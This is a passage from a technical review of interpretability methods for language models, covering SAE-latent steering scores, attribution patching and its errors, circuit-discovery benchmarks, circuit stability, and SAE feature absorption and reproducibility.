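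Latents that pass one test often fail the other. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each latent two scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most strongly. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how strongly the model favours a token on the list when the latent is amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

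Most latents scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, or low on both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no steering effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

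Selecting latents by their output scores improved steering on a standard benchmark. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over scores published by other researchers. Compared with using their own unfiltered latents, applying the best filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

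In mediation terms, these results suggest that many latents have exactly one path. Arad and colleagues don't frame their results this way, and the match is loose because their input score compares two lists of tokens instead of measuring a response to a prompt contrast. If the match holds, latents are more like the candidates in Du and colleagues' dense simulations, where HDMT was the most reliable method, than the sites in a genome-wide study, nearly all of which have neither path. Using the larger of the two p-values would then lose less statistical power, but one-path latents would produce more false positives.

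### Why two positive tests can still mislead

A latent can respond to the prompt and influence the answer without carrying any effect from one to the other. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them and ducks. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save it. Similarly, a change of prompt might raise a latent from 2 to 3 when the answer changes only if the latent exceeds 10. Clamping the latent at 20 would show a strong influence on the answer, even though the change of prompt has no effect through that latent.

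Averaging adds another problem. Suppose a latent behaves differently on two equally common kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Response to the contrast | Effect on the answer per unit | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the two averages gives an indirect effect of 1.5, even though the indirect effect is zero on every prompt. Multiplying averages can also hide a real effect. If the response and the effect per unit are both +1 on half the prompts and both −1 on the other half, each averages zero, but the indirect effect is +1 on every prompt. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance between the two quantities.

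Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, argues that a measure of indirect effects should be zero when no individual has an indirect effect, and shows that a popular family of measures used in human studies can fail this requirement. Patching meets it by calculating the indirect effect on each pair of prompts before averaging.

The genomic corrections also require the two tests to be independent, and using the same prompts for both can violate that requirement. A few unusual prompts with very large activations could produce a low p-value on both paths by chance. Using separate prompts for each test, as in *Look Before You Steer*, largely prevents this, but it doesn't show whether the latent responds and influences the answer on the same prompts. A sensible solution is to use the two tests only to shorten the list of latents, then patch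 the remaining ones on new pairs of prompts.

### Effects too small to matter

Nearly every component of a network has some route to the output, so almost no indirect effect is exactly zero. With enough prompts, a test will detect effects that nobody cares about. Suppose a component's average effect on the logit difference is 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across independent prompts. The expected z-score is

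z = 0.001 / (0.1 / √n),

where n is the number of prompts. This is 1 for 10,000 prompts and 10 for a million. The component hasn't changed, but it has gone from undetectable to overwhelmingly significant.

Controlling the FDR doesn't exclude components with negligible effects, because rejecting a null hypothesis of exactly zero is correct whenever the true effect isn't zero. A search could report nearly all of the million components with almost no false discoveries in the formal sense, and the list would be useless. Genomic studies have less of this problem because they rarely have enough participants to detect such small effects.

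The remedy is to include a minimum effect size in the null hypothesis. Instead of testing whether the average effect is zero, one tests whether its size is at most δ, the smallest effect worth reporting. For a positive effect,

z = (average effect − δ) / standard error.

With δ = 0.01, the component above will almost never pass. A component with an average effect of 0.02 and the same standard deviation has an expected z-score of 1 with 100 prompts and 10 with 10,000 prompts. The resulting p-values can go into the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as usual.

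Discarding every component whose estimated effect is below δ is different because it ignores the standard error. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.1, a component with a true effect of 0.005 will have an estimate above 0.01 about 31% of the time. Among a million such components, about 310,000 would pass this filter.

Researchers can't choose δ on statistical grounds alone. They could set it as a fraction of the total effect, preferably before looking at the scores. But a minimum effect for single components can also remove ones that matter together. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, while patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Part of this difference arises because they measured effects as changes in a ratio. Such changes multiply, so ten neurons that each raise the ratio by 50% would together raise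 it nearly 58-fold. However, they report that their findings hold under other measures, so it may be worth setting a minimum effect for groups of components too.

### What the comparison is with

A component's indirect effect depends on which prompts are contrasted. Vig and colleagues found the strongest neuron effects in the earliest layers when they replaced professions with "man" or "woman". When they used "person" instead and measured the probability of "they", the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly across layers.

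Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a sharper example, from the task in which GPT-2 has to work out that John, who is named twice, gave the book to Mary. Some heads help by detecting that a name occurs twice. One of these heads ranks second of 144 by damaging effect when the second prompt has no repeated name, but drops out of the top 26 when the second prompt merely swaps the names. This is probably because the swapped prompt still repeats a name, so the head does much the same thing on both prompts. Similarly, when Méloux and colleagues disturbed prompts with random noise, the connections that appeared important changed with the strength of the noise.

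Patching doesn't remove confounding from the contrast between prompts. "Nurse" and "man" differ in gender associations, but only "nurse" names a profession, so a neuron that detects professions could appear to carry gender bias. Mueller and colleagues raise the same issue about refusals, since a model might refuse a request because it is toxic or because it mentions a particular demographic group. If all the toxic prompts in a study mention such a group and none of the harmless ones do, patching will find components that distinguish the two sets, but it can't show whether those components detect toxicity or the mention of the group. Telling these apart requires adding harmless prompts that mention the group and toxic ones that don't.

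## How far can attribution patching be trusted as a first screen?

Attribution patching avoids running the model once per component by assuming that the output changes in a straight line as an activation changes.

Let a be a component's activation on the original ("clean") prompt, a′ its activation on the contrasting ("corrupted") prompt, and M the output of interest, such as a logit difference. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching replaces this with the first term of its Taylor expansion:

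estimated effect = (a′ − a) × (slope of M at a).

If the activation goes from 2 to 5 and the slope is −0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. For a component with many activations, such as an attention head, the estimate is the sum of these products.

The slopes together form the gradient, which a single backward pass computes for every component at once. Training uses the same calculation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

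The estimate has the same form as the product αβ. The difference a′ − a is the component's response to the change of prompt, like α, and the slope is the output's sensitivity to the component, like β. Attribution patching multiplies the two for each pair of prompts before averaging, which avoids the errors that come from multiplying averages. The slope is the weak point, because it describes the effect of a tiny change in the activation, and a patch often makes a large one.

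### When the slope misleads

Suppose a component feeds into a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The sigmoid's input is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one, so its output falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of about 0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies that slope by the input change of 12 and estimates an output change of 0.03, about 3% of the true change.

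The opposite error occurs when the slope is steep at the clean activation and then flattens. If the input goes from 0 to 6, the true change is 0.498, but the estimate is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5.

Integrated gradients, an older method for attributing a network's output to its inputs, repairs both errors by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. With five steps from −6 to 6, the slopes are:

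| Input | Slope |
|---|---|
| −3.6 | 0.0259 |
| −1.2 | 0.1779 |
| 1.2 | 0.1779 |
| 3.6 | 0.0259 |
| 6.0 | 0.0025 |

The average is 0.082, and 12 × 0.082 = 0.984, about 1% below the true change.

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a modest error in estimating one effect can hide most of the total. Suppose a component directly raises the output by 10 but causes later layers to lower it by 9, for a total effect of +1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, its estimate of that effect is −9.9 and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

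These errors are often large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error on the five most important components for 14 combinations of model and task. The error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15% to 22% for identifying who received an object (the "John gave a book to Mary" task), but 42% to 69% for recalling facts. Zhang and Wang traced the error mainly to the curvature of the network as a whole, which was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave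 errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections, or edges, between components. For an edge from u to v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the slope of the loss with respect to v's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and EAP scores them all in the same three passes. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges as a circuit.

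Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input words) in five different proportions and averages the slopes across the blends. This takes roughly five times as long as EAP.

A comparison of edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on six tasks in GPT-2 small measured faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when every edge outside it carries corrupted activations. The methods differed most on two tasks. In subject-verb agreement, where the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first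 MLP too low, and little else works without that edge. In naming the category of an object, EAP's circuit was only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while a version of EAP-IG was fully faithful at that size.

EAP-IG's scores correlate better with the exact effects than EAP's do, and it is better at picking out the few dozen most important edges. But it does not consistently estimate edges' effects more accurately. One likely reason is that blending the prompts moves every activation in the network together, whereas a patch moves only one. On the task with John and Mary, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores soon exceeded 0.8.

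### False positives and false negatives

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the common practice of ranking edges by attribution and then confirming them by patching or removing them. Kramár and colleagues recommend the same for components, and point out that false negatives are then a much worse problem than false positives. A false positive wastes only one run, because patching shows that the component does nothing, while a false negative goes undetected because it is never patched.

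Suppose that 100 of a million components matter, and that the 1,000 highest attribution scores include 90 of them. Patching those 1,000 removes the 910 that don't matter, provided it uses new prompts, but the 10 that the screen missed are never patched. HIMA loses mediators in the same way when it screens only on the beta path, from mediator to outcome. Controlling the FDR of the final list doesn't recover anything lost in screening.

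Kramár and colleagues therefore designed AtP* to reduce false negatives. It makes two changes, the first of which concerns attention. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from earlier tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is nearly 1, the function that produces the weights is nearly flat, like the sigmoid at 6. AtP* recalculates the weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

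The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the slopes that run through that layer, and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model in the example above has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten estimates stay at 0.1. Their total is 11, which is divided by the number of layers minus one, also 11, to give 1. The exact match with the true effect is luck, but the screen can now detect the component. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on the next.

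In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less total compute than every alternative except AtP*. Kramár and colleagues did not count false positives because they assumed activation patching would follow.

### Putting a limit on what the screen missed

One could check the discarded components by patching a random sample of them, but this works poorly when important components are rare. If 300 randomly chosen discards all have no effect, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discards matter. A million discards could still include nearly 10,000 that matter.

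Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets instead, so that every run tests many components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If the averages are 1.3 and 1.2, the component's estimated effect is 0.1. Unlike the usual test, theirs takes as its null hypothesis that the component's effect is at least some size θ, so a small p-value is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ.

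Ruling out a missed component of size θ requires every discarded component to pass this test, so the overall p-value is the largest of their p-values. The joint significance test uses the same logic, which needs no further correction for the number of components. The smallest θ that can be rejected is the upper limit on the size of any component the screen missed.

The limit depends on effects being roughly additive, meaning that patching two components together has about the same effect as the sum of patching each alone. The effects of the neurons that carry gender bias in GPT-2 were far from additive, at least when measured by a ratio of probabilities. The test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed.

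### Repairing the estimates

Zhang and Wang add the second term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature. They also divide this term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, and suggest distrusting estimates that score above about 0.3. For the sigmoid at 6, the second term raises the estimated change from 0.03 to 0.21. This still misses most of the effect, but the reliability score is about 6, well above the threshold. Zhang and Wang also offer a version that takes several smaller steps.

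In Pythia-410M, the 0.3 cutoff caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have missed it. The score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

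However, according to Zhang and Wang, the second-order term takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. Once a head looks suspicious, patching it seems simpler than computing the term.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents GUIDED-AP, a method that patches a small sample of components exactly, finds the median error of their attribution scores and adds it to the unchecked scores. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on patching the highest-scoring neurons. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction improves estimates of effect size but hardly changes which components make the shortlist.

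A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on fact recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the task with John and Mary.

The fact that a correction can carry over at all points to a problem for error control. If a component's attribution error has the same sign on most prompts, averaging over more prompts won't remove it. Suppose a component has no true effect, but its estimates average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 10,000 prompts, its z-score is 10. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept the component, correctly concluding that its average attribution score isn't zero, but only patching can show that its true effect is zero.

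### Benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. It plots faithfulness against size for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The area under this curve is the CPR (higher is better), and the area between the curve and 1 is the CMD (lower is better). Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. A faithfulness of 1.5 raises the CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in the CMD.

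They also trained a model with a known circuit and report the AUROC for it. This is the probability that an edge in the circuit scores higher than an edge outside it, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2, John and Mary | CMD, Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | CMD, Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
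| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG narrowly did best overall in the 2025 benchmark, with an average CMD of 0.068 across eleven combinations of task and model, compared with 0.075 for EAP. Exact patching did surprisingly badly in two of its tests. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few prompts because it is so slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

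The benchmark is a weak test of small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand. Both scores are areas over the full range of circuit sizes, so circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the result. EAP failed completely on subject-verb agreement below 1,000 edges (3% of GPT-2's total), but that failure would have added only about 0.03 to its CMD.

Several newer methods change the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output score, dividing it at each step in proportion to each input's contribution. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a version of RelP had the best CMD for Llama 3.1 on three of five tasks and the second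 best on the other two.

GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), also changes the backward pass and was designed to find faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang found that on 12 of 13 tasks it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads.

The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by training. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that the Matryoshka method had the highest CPR of the methods compared but also the worst CMD, and that most of its lead on the benchmark came from circuits that outperformed the full model. The best method therefore depends on whether one wants to find the parts that produce an answer or to reproduce everything the model does.

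Faithfulness is an imperfect measure of circuit quality. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found from different random seeds, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness sometimes did worse on held-out tests. A high average also doesn't rule out very low scores for individual circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 EAP circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of data they came from, and four scored zero or less.

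### Would other prompts give the same circuit?

At ICML 2026, Méloux and colleagues presented a study of how much circuits depend on the choice of prompts and settings. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the John and Mary task, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

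They first measured the exact effect of every edge on each prompt, which was feasible only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the scores are too noisy for reliable circuits. But averaging removes a lot of noise. Averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a z-score of 10 for an edge whose score has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Some of the instability must come from the cutoff that turns scores into a circuit. If two edges have average effects of 0.100 and 0.099 and only one can be included, the one selected will keep changing from sample to sample, even when both estimates are accurate.

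Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much the circuits change. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset, so each repeated some prompts and left out about 37% of the originals. They then ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

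| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| John and Mary | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| John and Mary | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| John and Mary | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
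| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. At 0.79 they share 88%.

Bootstrapping changes the circuits more than new data does. For Llama-3.2-1B on the task with John and Mary, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. This is odd because a new dataset is also a random sample, and in theory it should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. Something else probably differs between the datasets. Méloux and colleagues, however, take the result to mean that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes.

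Changing the settings could alter the circuit more than changing the prompts. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and patch type, and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. The lowest overlaps were 0.071 for the task with John and Mary and 0.086 for greater-than. The index is unstable for these circuits because they are tiny. The 0.071 comes from circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge. On subject-verb agreement, the overlap never fell below 0.53.

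The study covers only EAP and its relatives, on three simple tasks. Its circuits also often matched the full model poorly. Those for subject-verb agreement in the Llama models disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of prompts. Larger and more faithful circuits might be more stable. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, which can hide a stable core. Of the 464 edges that appeared at least once across 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small with many different settings, seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Different circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well.

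Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight model-task combinations, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes. Some software now includes a stability check, but the one described in *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses three resamples by default, which gives only three pairs to compare.

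A circuit can pass the 0.8 threshold, which is not an error rate, and still be wrong. Resampling reveals errors that change from sample to sample, but attribution patching tends to repeat the same errors. For example, if every prompt pair moves the sigmoid's input from 6 to −6, all 100 bootstrap samples will give an estimated effect of 0.03, when the true effect is about 0.995.

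## Are the features in sparse feature circuits sound units to test?

An error rate for a list of candidates is only as useful as the candidates themselves. Any laboratory can find a given CpG site again because it is a fixed position on the DNA, but a latent from one SAE may not appear in a second SAE trained on the same model.

This matters most for sparse feature circuits, whose features are SAE latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced them because attention heads and neurons respond to too many unrelated things to form interpretable circuits.

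### Building a circuit from latents

Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. They trained SAEs on the output of each attention block and each MLP, and on the residual stream after each layer. To find the circuit for subject-verb agreement, they compared prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". The method works as follows:

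1. Write every activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, which is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. The two add up to the original activation, so the model's output stays the same. Each latent becomes a node, and so does each error term.
2. Estimate each node's indirect effect by attribution patching with integrated gradients, using ten points between the two activations. If a latent for plural nouns goes from 0 to 3 and the average slope is 0.2, its score is 0.6. Average the scores over all pairs of prompts.
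3. Keep the nodes whose score, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold.
4. Score the edges between these nodes by multiplying the slopes along them. Suppose the plural-noun latent rises by 3, each unit raises a later latent by 0.5, and each unit of the later latent raises the preference for "are" by 0.4. The edge then scores 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Keep the edges that exceed a second threshold.

To measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average over the dataset. Suppose the right verb outscores the wrong one by 4 in the full model, by 2.6 with only the circuit intact, and by 0.5 with every node set to its average. The faithfulness is then (2.6 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.6. The completeness test removes the circuit and keeps everything else. A score near 0 means the rest of the model can't do the task on its own. Both tests start at layer 2, because early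 latents respond to particular words that may not occur in the held-out prompts.

In sparse feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's behaviour, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half. Some of the nodes in the feature circuits were error terms, which nobody can interpret, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Machine learning researchers found latents easier to interpret than neurons, rating random latents 53 out of 100, latents from an agreement circuit 62 and random neurons 33.

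### Removing a gender signal

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a biased classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender. Its circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

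| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on gender. The repaired classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, although the researchers repaired it without using any. The neurons did worse, even though the researchers gave them an unfair advantage by choosing them based on their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data.

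This is good evidence that the 55 latents together carried most of the gender signal. It is weaker evidence about each latent, because the result would hardly change if ten of them were unrelated to gender and had little effect on the classifier.

Marks and colleagues automated most of the last experiment. They collected passages in which Pythia-70M confidently predicted the next token, grouped them by what happened inside the model, and treated each group as a behaviour. They then computed a circuit for each group, which produced thousands of circuits. One group contained number sequences, and its circuit combined latents that add one to any number with latents that detect a repeated pattern around a "3".

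The passages had no contrasting prompts, so the researchers scored each node by the estimated effect of setting it to zero. This tests the beta path but not the alpha path. The researchers call evaluating these groups and circuits an important open problem, so nobody knows what share of the thousands of them is wrong.

### A threshold in place of an error rate

Marks and colleagues chose the node threshold separately for each circuit. They used 0.2 for simple sentences and 0.4 for number sequences. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does", they used 0.1 to keep the number of nodes small enough for people to label. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so most of the behaviour lay outside the circuit they interpreted.

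The error rate at such a threshold depends on how much the effects vary between prompt pairs. Suppose 10,000 latents have no average effect and researchers average over 300 independent prompt pairs. If each latent's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, about 5 of the 10,000 averages will exceed 0.1 in magnitude by chance. If the standard deviation is 1, about 830 will. Readers can't tell from the finished circuit alone which case applies.

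The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 use a different unit, the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. This network learns to imitate the computation of the MLPs instead of reconstructing activations. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so one latent can replace a chain of similar SAE latents. The graph describes a replacement model built from these latents, so researchers have to confirm what it shows by intervening on the original model. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so researchers can't use it to calculate a standard error across prompts.

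### Splitting and absorption

A latent may also cover only part of a concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and words beginning with a capital "L". This is called splitting, and it happens more in larger SAEs.

Splitting is harmless to a reader who notices it, but it can leave each of a concept's latents below a threshold that the whole concept would pass. Suppose the concept "starts with L" has an average effect of 0.12, and the two latents account for 0.06 each. A threshold of 0.1 excludes both. Geneticists can address the corresponding problem by testing a whole gene instead of its individual methylation sites.

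Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with "S" but did not activate on "short". A second latent, which detected "short", activated instead. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and because it was about five times as active, it contributed about as much of that concept as the main latent normally would. Removing the second latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing it had no significant effect if the researchers first took out its "starts with S" component.

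SAE training favors absorption. Representing "short" with two latents, one for the word and one for its first letter, adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. Letting the "short" latent represent both adds only λ and reconstructs the activation equally well. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

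Absorption differs from the leakage between CpG sites. A site next to a real mediator only appears to have an effect, and a joint regression can in principle remove that false effect. The "short" latent does carry the first letter, so the non-zero effect from patching it is correct, but its label is wrong.

Absorption also hides how the concepts are related. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, concept A was present in 25% of samples and concept B in 5%, always together with A, so the correlation between the concepts is 0.40. The SAE learned one latent for "A without B" and another for "A and B together". The two latents are never active at the same time, so their correlation is −0.11. Methods that adjust for correlated mediators would treat the two latents as nearly unrelated.

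For a safety search, the worrying case is a deception latent that is active on most lies but inactive on one particular kind. Someone who monitors only that latent would miss those lies.

### Would another training run find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions. Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0. The share of latents that met this threshold was 42% for an SAE with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% for one with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

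Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found latents to be more reproducible. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. A typical latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. However, they used a looser criterion, comparing only decoder directions. Their SAEs were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller SAEs.

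Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. A search that selects latents by their effect should therefore be more reproducible than one would expect from the overall percentages.

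Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents in GPT-2 rarely reappeared across runs, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. For example, one SAE might learn the directions north and east while another learns north-east and north-west. None of the directions match, but both pairs span the same plane. As with genes, it may make more sense to test such a group than its individual members.

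Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable latents. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents closely matched latents from the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% of latents closely matched.

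Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which requires training several SAEs instead of one. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

### Testing the labels of reasoning latents

A stable feature can still be mislabelled. The preprint *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting a few words into ordinary text activates many latents that seem to represent reasoning. It also explains why SAEs might favour such latents. Suppose a penalty sets every coefficient below 0.15 to zero. A cue such as "wait" that always points in one direction with strength 1 would survive. The rest of the reasoning might be equally strong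 overall but spread over 100 directions with a strength of 0.1 each, and the penalty would erase all of it.

The 45% to 90% of latents that respond to inserted words include some that respond only weakly. Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 23% and 66% of latents showed a large effect, defined as a rise in average activation of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting words and counted the strongest effect for each latent, which raises these percentages.

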